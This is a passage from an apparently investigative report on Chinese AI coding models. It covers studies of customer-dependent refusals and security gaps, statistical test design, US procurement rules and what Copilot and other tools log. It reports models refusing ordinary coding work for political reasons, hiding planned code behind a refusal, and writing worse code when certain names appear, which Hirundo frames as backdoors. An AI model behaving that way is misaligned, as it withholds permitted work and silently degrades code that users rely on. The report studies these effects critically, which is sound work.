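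To test whether the models objected to military and police work in general, Booz Allen wrote matching tasks about Russia, replacing Volt Typhoon with Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group. This is a sensible control, but the account of the results contradicts itself. Booz Allen states in the appendix that every Chinese vendor completed the Russian version and refused the Chinese version "in all cases". DeepSeek's average refusal rate was 8 percent, so it cannot have refused every Chinese version. In the next sentence, Booz Allen extends the pattern to "all five vendors", which would include the maker of Claude. Booz Allen also states in the appendix that each prompt has two versions, but lists eleven tasks about China and nine about Russia.

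One of the researchers gave a partial explanation in the webinar, saying that the refusals they reported were cases in which a model always accepted the Russian version and always or almost always rejected the Chinese one. If the researchers selected the examples for that contrast, those examples don't show that it holds across the whole set. It is still fairly clear that some models refuse selectively, because MiniMax and Qwen refused far more often than Claude, and some of the models' answers cited Chinese restrictions directly.

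CrowdStrike had found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Sometimes the model wrote a full plan, including pieces of code, in its reasoning trace (the intermediate text that some models write before answering) and then replied only that it couldn't assist. VentureBeat reported the result as a refusal rate of nearly half for politically sensitive prompts in general, but CrowdStrike's figure covers only the Falun Gong requests.

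On ordinary work, by contrast, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that Qwen refused fewer of 1,126 coding prompts from real users' conversations than any other model tested. Few engineers will get a political refusal, and those who do will notice it, whereas a missing access check can reach a finished product unseen. The harder cases fall between an open refusal and a hidden flaw. In one of Booz Allen's examples, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning but then wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist.

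### Whether real prompts name a customer

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural. He argued that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding model that she worked for the FBI, and that political or institutional keywords may change a model's output in any case. If he is right, the experiments tested a situation that seldom arises in practice.

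In the webinar, the Booz Allen researchers replied that people do write such things, especially at start-ups. For example, a developer may explain that a database has to be ready for production because it is going to a federal customer. They added that researchers who use models every day write leaner prompts than the average developer. This is plausible, but they offered no count of real prompts to support it.

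Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, gave Fox News a better reason to take the effect seriously. The source files that agent software sends to a model often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them, and that notice could have the same effect as the phrase in the experiments. The engineer at the power utility in the first section could therefore trigger the effect without mentioning her employer when she asks for a range check, because her editor may send the utility's name with every file.

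None of the three companies has published a test of this. In their experiments, they put the customer's name in the system prompt, where a model is likely to treat it as important. A licence notice among thousands of lines of code might have less influence or none. Heim himself thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

### Weights and intent

CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek-R1's weights and tested them directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the refusals or the weaker code. How Booz Allen accessed the models is less clear. Its report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the points of access, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Part of what Booz Allen measured may therefore have come from somebody else's server, and might not apply to a company that runs Qwen on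 its own hardware or buys it from an American host.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. The company suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject has unplanned effects on others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad might behave badly in general when the name appears, which could include writing careless code.

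Booz Allen's researchers found that when the prompt named a US federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, even for a task with no political content, and then produced worse code. The researchers concluded that this reasoning interfered with the coding. They said they did not know the root cause and acknowledged that the firm had no proof of deliberate flaws.

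Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On the company's own test of 500 political questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. After the retraining, the three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model built working programs about as often as the original.

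Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability "is in the weights". CrowdStrike's test of a downloaded model had already made that likely, so the more interesting result is that the political bias and the security gap shrank together. But retraining changes many things at once. Testing a third copy, retrained on something unrelated to politics, would help show whether removing the political alignment narrowed the gap.

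The gap may remain even though it is no longer statistically significant. With 190 programs per customer, Hirundo would have missed a gap half the original size about four times out of five. The anoni.net community reports that the modified model still showed one significant gap, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as a response to the type of organisation rather than its country.

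Hirundo calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which is a stronger claim than Booz Allen or CrowdStrike made. Hirundo also offers a fix for the problem it describes, Booz Allen sells AI model evaluations and technology services to the US government, and CrowdStrike sells security software. Each company therefore had more reason to publish an alarming result than a dull one. That doesn't make their measurements wrong, but independent replications would be more useful than a fourth study from a similar company.

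### Replications and comparisons

There are few such replications. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes failing to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and warns that the approach may have been at fault. A commenter in the discussion thread examined the data and concluded that DeepSeek-R1 had written insecure code about 85 percent of the time even without political phrases. CrowdStrike's figure was 19 percent. The two groups evidently used very different standards for what counts as insecure, and if 85 percent of programs are insecure without a political phrase, adding one can't raise the rate much.

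As of November 1, 2026, the anoni.net community had found no outside replication of Hirundo's experiment and no response from the Qwen team. The US government does not appear to have published a similar experiment on Chinese models.

A study of two American models suggests how much results can vary when there is probably no real effect. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and ran a scanner over the code. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the scanner flagged 48 problems with no description and between 34 and 71 with the various descriptions. The researchers saw no systematic pattern, but the highest count was 48 percent above the count with no description, a larger relative increase than CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. That result would have looked newsworthy if it had been reported alone.

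Many things in a prompt besides politics can also affect security. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested four models on requests with demands that compete with security, such as keeping the code simple. Without these demands, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest rate of secure code, at 37 of 75 tasks, or 49 percent. Under the different kinds of pressure, its rate fell to between 1 and 19 percent. The researchers designed these demands as attacks, so everyday requests should do less damage. Still, the drop of 30 to 48 percentage points is about two to three times Hirundo's largest gap of 15 points. Under the most extreme pressure, DeepSeek and the American models all failed, so DeepSeek was no longer at a disadvantage.

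DeepSeek's low baseline for code security matters to every buyer, while the political effects may not. But that finding covers only one model, and Booz Allen found Kimi K2.5 more secure than Claude. These results don't support a generalization about Chinese models, and Booz Allen's advice that infrastructure operators remove all of them goes further than its own data on code quality support.

### How many runs a test needs

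An organisation can run the same kind of experiment on its own tasks, but it needs more runs than most people would guess. Suppose a model writes flawed code for a neutral customer 40 percent of the time. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites earlier research that found weaknesses in nearly 40 percent of GitHub Copilot's code. If naming the organisation raises the rate by 19 percent in relative terms, as in Hirundo's main comparison, the new rate would be 47.6 percent.

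Two conventions determine the number of runs. The first is a 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where none exists. The second is 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of runs for each version of the prompt is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

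The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two conventions. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, which here is 0.240 + 0.249 = 0.489. The rates differ by 0.076, and the square of that is 0.0058. The formula gives about 665 runs, and a slightly more exact version gives 668, so a fair test takes about 670 runs with the organisation's name and another 670 without it.

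| Flaw rate without the phrase | Flaw rate with it | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 59% | 70% (Hirundo's contractors) | about 300 |
| 19% | 27.2% (CrowdStrike's Tibetan control system) | about 410 |
| 40% | 47.6% | about 670 |
| 5% | 7.5% | about 1,470 |

By this standard, Hirundo's 190 programs per contractor and CrowdStrike's 250 runs per combination were both too few. Small experiments can still produce statistically significant results, but those results tend to overstate the true difference, because only an unusually large measured difference reaches significance.

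A handful of trial prompts cannot show whether naming an organisation makes the code less secure. If the true flaw rate is 40 percent with or without the name, then in ten runs of each version, the version with the name would still produce at least two more flawed programs about a quarter of the time. An engineer could easily conclude from such a test that a harmless phrase was dangerous, or miss a real effect.

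The 670 runs should cover many tasks. If a model has a blind spot in a particular login form, repeating that request hundreds of times measures only that blind spot. The utility could take 67 tasks from its own backlog, including some for its relay software, and run each ten times in each of two versions. In one version the source files would carry the utility's usual licence notice, and in the other a notice from an invented gardening shop. The utility should then compare the two versions task by task. A third version, with the name of a foreign utility, would help separate the effect of the country from that of the industry, but would add another 670 runs.

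The people or programs that judge the code should not see which version it came from. Where possible, they should run the code and attack it, as Hirundo did. The utility should count refusals separately. It should also write down its main comparison before it starts, so that nobody later picks the most striking of many comparisons.

Other questions need far fewer runs. About 100, spread over different tasks, are enough to estimate how often a model writes flawed code on the utility's own work, to within roughly ten percentage points. For most organisations that figure is more useful than the effect of a name, because it determines how much review the code needs and they can compare it with the figure for an American model. Detecting frequent refusals takes even fewer runs. A model that refuses 54 percent of a certain kind of request has only a 2 percent chance of accepting five in a row.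 At a refusal rate of 8 percent, though, it would take 36 requests to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one refusal.

Each result applies only to the model and setup tested. None of the three companies' published experiments covers Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that Copilot now offers. The utility would have to test K3 through Copilot, with the context Copilot sends, and repeat the test when the model changes.

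## Government orders, laws and procurement rules

American restrictions on Chinese models apply to government agencies and the companies that work for them. The restrictions are based on who developed or controls a model, not on test results like those of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen. They differ in what they cover, so a tool allowed under one contract may violate the terms of another.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it names | Does it cover code written with the model? | Dates |
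|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates, and other companies' products built with DeepSeek | Unclear | Dated July 24, 2026; published October 20 |
| FAR 52.204-30 | Federal contractors and their subcontractors | Whatever the applicable orders name | Yes, if using the model was part of performing the contract | A check every three months; reports in 3 and then 10 business days |
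| Defence authorization act, military provision | The Defense Department and its contractors | DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer and related companies | Yes, if using the model was part of performing the contract | Became law in December 2025 |
| Defence authorization act, intelligence provision | Intelligence agencies and contractors that run their systems | The DeepSeek application and its successors | No | Became law in December 2025 |
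| General Services Administration clause | Companies that sell language-model products to the government | No company; it has terms on foreign origin and control | Generally no | In force since October 19, 2026 |

### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. The order is dated July 24, but DHS published it on October 20 (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). DeepSeek had released a new model a couple of days before the news (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026). That release can't have prompted an order dated July, but the order still covers the new model because it names the company and its affiliates rather than particular versions.

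The ban on purchases took effect immediately and extends to agencies' lists of approved products and to online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove existing products immediately or request an exception within 60 days, giving a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on each request. Bot Mutiny reports that the published notice does not specify when the 60 days begin. The deadline was September 22 if counted from July 24, or is December 19 if counted from publication. The earlier date fell four weeks before the public could read the order. DHS encourages but does not require agencies to monitor their network traffic, add logging and flag unusual activity until the products are removed.

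The order exempts national security systems and the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence, but it covers some critical infrastructure. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, have to comply because it is part of the Department of Energy. The order doesn't apply to engineers at nearby privately owned utilities.

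The order's phrase "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" is difficult for code auditors to interpret. Bot Mutiny goes through the order's terms and mentions no definition of the phrase. It surely includes a chatbot that sends its questions to a DeepSeek model, and probably a product whose supplier trained its own model from DeepSeek's weights. A payroll program that contains no AI is a harder case, because if one of the supplier's programmers wrote the tax calculations with DeepSeek's help, the program was "developed using" DeepSeek in the ordinary sense of the words.

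The risks DHS cites suggest a narrower meaning. Most concern data, such as prompts that carry government information to servers in China, and the finished payroll program sends no prompts. DHS also warns that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. This is closer to the worry about code, but it still concerns the model rather than the code it writes. Under the widest reading, even Kimi K2, and with it Cursor's Composer 2, could count as developed using a DeepSeek implementation, because Moonshot based Kimi K2's architecture on that of DeepSeek's V3 model. DHS is unlikely to have meant that. Still, a company that sells software to civilian agencies would be wise to record which of its code came from DeepSeek, since it may be asked before anyone has settled what the phrase means.

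If the narrower reading is right, the order does not cover Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM models. An agency could remove DeepSeek entirely and still use Kimi K3 in GitHub Copilot. Moving DeepSeek to an American host probably would not avoid the order, because a downloaded DeepSeek model is still a DeepSeek product and the warning about malware applies wherever it runs.

### What contractors have to do

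DHS addressed its DeepSeek order to agencies, while contractors' duties come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The FAR's standard clause *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) forbids contractors to supply prohibited products to the government or to use them "as part of the performance of the contract". DHS orders apply to contracts that civilian agencies award, and orders from the Secretary of Defense apply to military contracts. The clause therefore does not bind a company that works only for the Pentagon to the DeepSeek order.

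The clause and its companion for bidders, FAR's *52.204-29*, set out a sequence of duties:

1. Before bidding, the company searches for the phrase "FASCSA order" in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's website for contractors. The letters stand for the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind these orders.
2. Once it holds the contract, it repeats the search at least every three months, or as often as the contracting officer advises.
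3. If a new order could affect its supply chain, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied or used anything the order prohibits.
4. If it finds something, or a subcontractor reports something, it has three business days to tell the government. The report includes the contract number, the product, the company named in the order, the vendor and any steps already taken.
5. Within ten business days of that report, it describes what it had done to prevent the problem and what more it will do.

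The contractor must also put the same terms in its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software and services. The only exception is the search required every three months, which only the main contractor has to do.

An order issued after the government invited bids becomes binding on that contract only if the contracting officer adds it. The duties to check and report apply either way. For example, a 2025 contract to maintain a benefits website may not yet prohibit DeepSeek, but if the company discovers that a programmer used DeepSeek on the website, it must report this within three business days. It is less clear whether the order applies to companies that answered an invitation issued between July 24 and October 20, 2026, when the order existed but DHS had not yet published it in the Federal Register. Those companies should ask the contracting officer.

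The reasonable inquiry covers only information "in the entity's possession" and, by definition, need not include an audit by the company's own staff or by outsiders. A company with no records of its developers' AI use will therefore have less to find and report than one with good records. The prohibition itself is not limited to information the company possesses, so a contractor could make an honest inquiry, find nothing and still have broken the contract.

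The line between an inquiry and an audit is also unclear. If an engineer has set Claude Code to use DeepSeek's address, the settings file on her work laptop is information in the company's possession. Asking her about it is plainly an inquiry, but searching 400 laptops for similar files looks much like an audit. A company that takes the prohibition seriously will probably search them anyway.

It is also unclear what counts as "use". When the first order under the 2018 act was issued, concerning the Swiss software company Acronis, lawyers writing in the National Law Review said that contractors could only speculate about which uses the clause prohibits. On any natural reading, a programmer who has DeepSeek write code for the benefits website is using it to perform the contract, but one who uses it only on the company's recruitment page is not. The answer is less clear for, say, an internal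 testing tool that DeepSeek helped to write and that the company runs on all its projects.

The report form is also awkward to use for AI. Its "model number" field is for the manufacturer's part number, and it has no field for a host or a base model. A contractor who found Claude Code running on DeepSeek would have to explain this in the item description.

In a general rewrite of the FAR, DHS moved the prohibition to section 40.202(e) and the procedures to 40.204-1, according to its *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*. Newer contracts may cite those numbers, so an auditor who searches only for the earlier clause number may miss them.

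### Military and intelligence work

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, covers much of what the DHS order leaves out. Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to exclude from its systems AI made by DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer and businesses tied to High-Flyer. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI on defence contracts. For code, the restriction on contractors matters more than the ban on the department's own systems, because it can apply to a supplier's programmers even when the finished software contains no AI. The section also addresses AI from other companies in China and other adversary countries, so a defence contractor would need to check the definition before treating Kimi or Qwen as acceptable.

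The provision on intelligence agencies is narrower because it covers an application rather than a company. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), it prohibits "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" on the national security systems of intelligence agencies, including those that contractors operate. The Director of National Intelligence must develop standards for removal, and there are exceptions for national security and research. A DeepSeek model that an American firm hosts under another name may not count as the DeepSeek application, though few security officers would want to rely on that interpretation on a classified network.

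Congress passes a new defence authorization act every year, usually in December, so contractors should check these definitions against the fiscal 2027 act before relying on them.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which many other agencies buy. In March 2026 it proposed a clause that would have gone much further than the DeepSeek order by barring contractors from using foreign AI on GSA contracts. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes the draft as including any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American systems as those developed and produced in the United States. Contractors could not have used Cursor's Composer 2 on GSA contracts, because its Kimi base would have been a foreign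 component. French and Canadian models would also have been barred.

Industry objected, and in June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that American companies develop and operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors thought this draft was better but still wanted changes, according to *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, and the possible exclusion of open-source AI among their complaints. The trade group ACT (2026) wanted a risk-based standard instead of absolute language about foreign components, and an exemption for developers who publish a model but don't host it. An Nvidia executive summarized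 the general objection: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship."

That argument is somewhat persuasive if the concern is that government data will leak, but less so if the concern is what the model learned in training, because a model writes the same code on a secure American server as anywhere else.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause now applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is part of what Nvidia wanted.

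The most important change for coding tools is to the clause's scope. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses internally. For example, if the Treasury buys an AI coding assistant for its own programmers, the seller has to comply. The clause usually does not apply when a contractor's programmers use the same assistant to write software for the Treasury, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

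The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause introduced a distinction that affects most Chinese models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a "fully open model" is one whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. An "open-weight model" comes without the training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass on the terms about foreign origin and control for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which include Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek's models. The distinction makes sense, because outsiders who can inspect the training data have at least some chance of finding what a developer put there.

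The clause also gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation and seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. A supplier that swapped its base model and saw no such effect might conclude that the seven-day rule did not apply. The clause still has critics. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation said parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

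### Official warnings and recommendations

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory about DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI developers. The agencies accuse the six of malicious distillation, training a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. They say that since at least late 2024 the companies have taken billions of tokens from leading American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory does not prohibit anyone from using the six companies' models. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite the advisory.

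An accusation about how a company obtained its training data makes later restrictions more likely, though it is not evidence that the resulting model writes unsafe code or sends data to China. The House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash devote one of their five groups of recommendations to penalizing this kind of extraction. A company that builds a product on one of the six developers' models should at least know how long it would take to replace that model.

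Another group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen explain the reasoning by comparing AI with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model which others have adapted and renamed is far harder to trace than a radio on a mast, which someone could go and inspect.

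The AI bill of materials that the committees recommend would fill a gap in the rules. An agency can't remove every product that contains DeepSeek unless suppliers disclose their base models, and a contractor's reasonable inquiry covers only what the contractor already knows. But a list of the models inside a product would not normally include the models used to write the product's code. The payroll program with DeepSeek-generated tax calculations could come with a complete and accurate bill of materials that doesn't mention DeepSeek. All of these are proposals, and a committee report creates no duties.

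### Rules in the states and other countries

Several American states restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its rise to fame in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes Virginia's order, which covers agencies' employees and contract staff, as well as contractors using equipment that the state owns or leases. The order also forbids anyone to use DeepSeek over a state wireless network, which on its face includes visitors using their own laptops. The state can check compliance fairly easily because it controls the equipment and the network. But a contractor's programmer who uses DeepSeek at home on her own computer appears to break none of the order's three prohibitions, even if the state later runs her code.

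Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. A few days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' personal data. That order applied to DeepSeek rather than its users, who could still run the downloaded weights.

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database issued a warning about tracking in Claude Code, an American tool. The warning concerned the client, not the model behind it, so banning Claude models does not solve the problem if developers run Claude Code with DeepSeek. To act on such a warning, an organisation has to find every installed copy, record its version number and check which addresses it contacts. American and European companies with engineers in China have to consider both sets of rules,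 and one government may have warned about a tool that satisfies the other.

### A company with no government work

A private company should first confirm that it has no government work. The FAR clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a firm that sells a scheduling component to a larger contractor may be subject to the DeepSeek order even if it has never dealt with an agency. Its lawyers can check by searching its sales contracts for the clause numbers.

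If they find nothing, none of the American rules described here prevents the company from writing code with a Chinese model. A privately owned utility could have Kimi write the software for its protective relays, and these rules would not require it to tell anyone or keep a record. They also don't require the maker of the utility's code editor to disclose the editor's base model. Regulators' general security and supplier-management requirements may still apply to the relays, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

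Chinese models also carry other legal duties. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some developers' newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, even if they downloaded the weights for free. Clients can also ban the models by contract. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what others may send to a listed company but not what they may obtain from it. The listing therefore doesn't restrict downloading Zhipu's open models, but sending Zhipu proprietary American source code may require an export licence, even if the code has no military use. ZCode's hidden uploads could have sent such code to Zhipu without an American employer's knowledge.

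Everything else is advice. Booz Allen thinks infrastructure operators should remove all Chinese models, and the House committees want companies to know what they are running. The interim measures that DHS suggests to agencies would suit private companies equally well. Logging is probably the most useful of them, because without logs a company can't account for this year's requests if a client or a new law requires it to next year.

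## What suppliers disclose and what administrators can see

A company that kept no logs can still ask its suppliers for theirs. GitHub Copilot is a useful example because GitHub documents its records in detail and has offered two Chinese models. Administrators can see which models developers may select and, with some gaps, which ones they used. In Copilot and other tools, it is harder to learn what a model was built from.

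### Which models Copilot allows

GitHub gave individual subscribers access to Kimi K2.7 Code on July 1, 2026, and later extended it to Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, its plans for organisations. According to GitHub's *Kimi K2.7 now available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, the model was off by default on those plans, and users could not select it until an administrator enabled its policy. Kimi K3 followed in August under the same rule.

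GitHub then made most other models available without an administrator's approval. Under the policy in GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), a newly released model is on unless an administrator has switched off the default or disabled that model. The policy took effect gradually between August 26 and September 1. It never applies to open-weight models. *About default availability of Copilot models* lists DeepSeek, Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3 as exclusions, along with preview models and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement.

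If Kimi K3 is available in a company's Copilot Business account, somebody at the company probably switched it on. The account's audit log records policy changes, so it should show when that happened.

The exclusion depends on whether a model's weights are public, not on where the model comes from. GitHub's announcements describe Kimi as "open-weight" and don't mention China, though The Stack's *Another win for Moonshot AI and China's tech industry* does. An administrator who had never heard of Moonshot could approve the model without realising that their company's rules on Chinese models applied. If a supplier trained a model from Kimi and kept the new weights private, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, the exclusion might not cover it.

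An auditor should export the following from Copilot:

- the enterprise's list of models, with the state of each one and the setting of the default policy
- the same list for every organisation within the enterprise, because an enterprise administrator can leave a model optional and let each organisation's owner decide
- any rules that allow particular models for particular organisations, a feature that GitHub's *Target Copilot models to organizations with model rules* (2026) introduced as a preview in May
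- the audit log's entries on policy changes during the period under review.

According to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*, a model can be enabled, disabled, or delegated either to a lower level of the enterprise or to the default policy. A delegated model's setting changes whenever its parent setting does, so an export of these settings from December doesn't establish what developers could select in September. Auditors need the change log to determine that.

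These settings show which models developers are permitted to use, not which ones they use. They also don't cover every model a developer can reach from the same editor. GitHub notes that users of Visual Studio Code can add models beyond those in their Copilot subscription, and a developer may have a personal subscription with different models. An auditor who finds Kimi disabled knows that the company's Copilot plan did not offer it, but can't rule out its use on that developer's computer.

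### Which models developers used

Copilot has several records of use, each with a different gap.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage report | Tokens and credits for each day, model and user, for up to 31 days | Which repository the user was working on |
| Usage metrics | Chat activity and changed lines of code by model | The model behind code completions and command-line use |
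| Audit log | Policy changes, and agents' actions on GitHub's website | Prompts that developers send from their own computers |
| Label on a response | The model that gave that answer | Any view across the whole organisation |

The best place to start is GitHub's AI usage report, which totals usage by date, model and username, according to GitHub's *Billing reports reference*. In August GitHub added input and output token counts for each model, according to its *Per-model token breakdown in the usage report* (2026). A full year requires twelve reports, and an account can request only one at a time. Dates are in Coordinated Universal Time, so an evening session in California appears under the next day's date.

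Suppose the power utility's report for October shows that Kimi K3 generated 400,000 tokens for one engineer over six days. That is good evidence that she used K3 through Copilot. It doesn't show whether she was working on the protective relays or the recruitment website, or whether she kept any of the code, since Copilot has no record that links a model to particular lines. If K3 is missing from the report, it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody used it through the utility's Copilot plan that month. The engineer could still have run K3 in another tool, which the report wouldn't show.

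Automatic model selection used to make these records much less informative. Copilot can choose a model for each task based on its difficulty and the load on GitHub's systems, and until this spring the usage metrics recorded this activity only as "Auto". GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now resolve auto model selection to actual models* (2026) promised "a complete and accurate view" of the models in use, but GitHub's current list of fields still includes "auto" for requests that it couldn't attribute to a model, as well as "unknown" and "others". An auditor should report how much activity falls under these three labels, because some of it could belong to the model in question.

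The metrics also don't separate automatic choices from manual ones. An organisation that finds a restricted model in use therefore can't tell from them whether to talk to the developer who chose it or change a setting because the software chose it. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* states that automatic selection respects administrators' policies, so it should never choose a Kimi model that the company has left disabled. The Japanese news site クラウド Watch (2026) reports that in October GitHub announced the general release of another automatic selector, Copilot Fusion. Before relying on the metrics reports, an organisation that uses Fusion should check that they name the models Fusion chose.

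An auditor can check the model names in the usage report by sending a few requests from a test account on a day with little other Copilot use and noting which model answers each one. Copilot Chat shows the model's name when the user hovers over a response, and the command-line version prints it in the terminal. If these names don't match the report, the auditor can ask GitHub about the specific mismatch.

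The models behind code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, are harder to identify. The model breakdown in the usage metrics excludes completions, and GitHub's hosting page identifies the company that hosts the models behind them but not the models themselves. Many developers encounter AI most often through these suggestions, so an auditor should ask GitHub in writing which models produce them.

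GitHub's audit log records what agents do on its website, such as opening a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). The main fields listed in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* identify the agent's session and action but not its model. The guide describes a view of the past 180 days, so an auditor who began on December 5, 2026 could look back to June 8. To log prompts sent from developers' machines, GitHub says customers need their own solution, such as hooks, which are small scripts that copy events from the command-line tool to a company's logging service. In November GitHub also began letting companies stream agent activity to Microsoft's Agent 365, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*.

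### How quickly the list changes

GitHub will remove Kimi K3 from Copilot on December 14, just over four months after adding it. KIberblick's *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (2026) reports that GitHub named a successor for each of the other five models it is retiring that day but listed K3's as "To be announced". An organisation that chose K3 for sensitive work and tested it in October will have little time to use the results. It also doesn't yet know whether the next open-weight model will come from Moonshot, another Chinese developer or someone else.

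GitHub gives about a month's notice of a retirement. It told customers on September 18 about six models that it retired on October 19, and it announced K3's retirement on November 13. New models can arrive with no notice. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reports that two new Microsoft models became available by default on November 17, the day GitHub announced them. Organisations can avoid this by switching off the default policy, but then they have to approve replacements by hand before the old models are retired.

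Models can also stay in use after they are removed from the menu. GitHub removed Claude Opus 5 from the menu on November 16 but kept it as what it calls a "runtime refusal fallback". KBY Technologies interprets this to mean that Copilot can pass a request to Opus 5 if the chosen model declines it, which seems the natural reading. If it is right, developers can get answers from a model they cannot choose, so an auditor needs a list that includes fallback models as well as those on the menu.

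Suppliers' web pages also change. GitHub's July hosting page listed all open-weight models as hosted on Azure, which was no longer accurate once K3 arrived. An auditor should save a dated copy of each page and export the model settings before December 14, in case K3 disappears from the settings.

### Cursor, Kiro and Claude Code

Cursor and Amazon's Kiro also have automatic modes. When Amazon introduced Kiro's in 2025, it described a mix of leading models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and specialised models that it did not name, so an administrator who approved the mode that year approved some models without knowing what they were. Before approving it for sensitive work, a company should ask Amazon for the full current list of models and whether it can restrict the mode to some of them.

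Cursor administrators could already export usage by model in 2025. Such an export is a good record of which models developers used if the model names are informative. But an accurate export could have listed every Composer 2 request under that name without mentioning Kimi, Composer 2's base model. For Composer 2.5, an auditor can at least look up the base model in Cursor's announcement.

Claude Code has a different weakness. Anthropic lets companies distribute settings that users can't override, including the address to which the program sends its requests. If a company hasn't fixed that address, a developer can point the program at DeepSeek, and Anthropic's usage reports won't include those requests because they never reach Anthropic. A sudden fall in one developer's reported usage may therefore mean that she has changed the address, or only that she is on holiday.

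Developers can also run OpenAI's Codex agent and Anthropic's Claude agent inside Copilot. According to GitHub's lists, automatic selection uses only OpenAI models in Codex and only Anthropic models in Claude. This makes the choice of model narrower and more predictable than in a general automatic mode, so it may suit a team that has approved only one company's models.

### Processor lists and AI bills of materials

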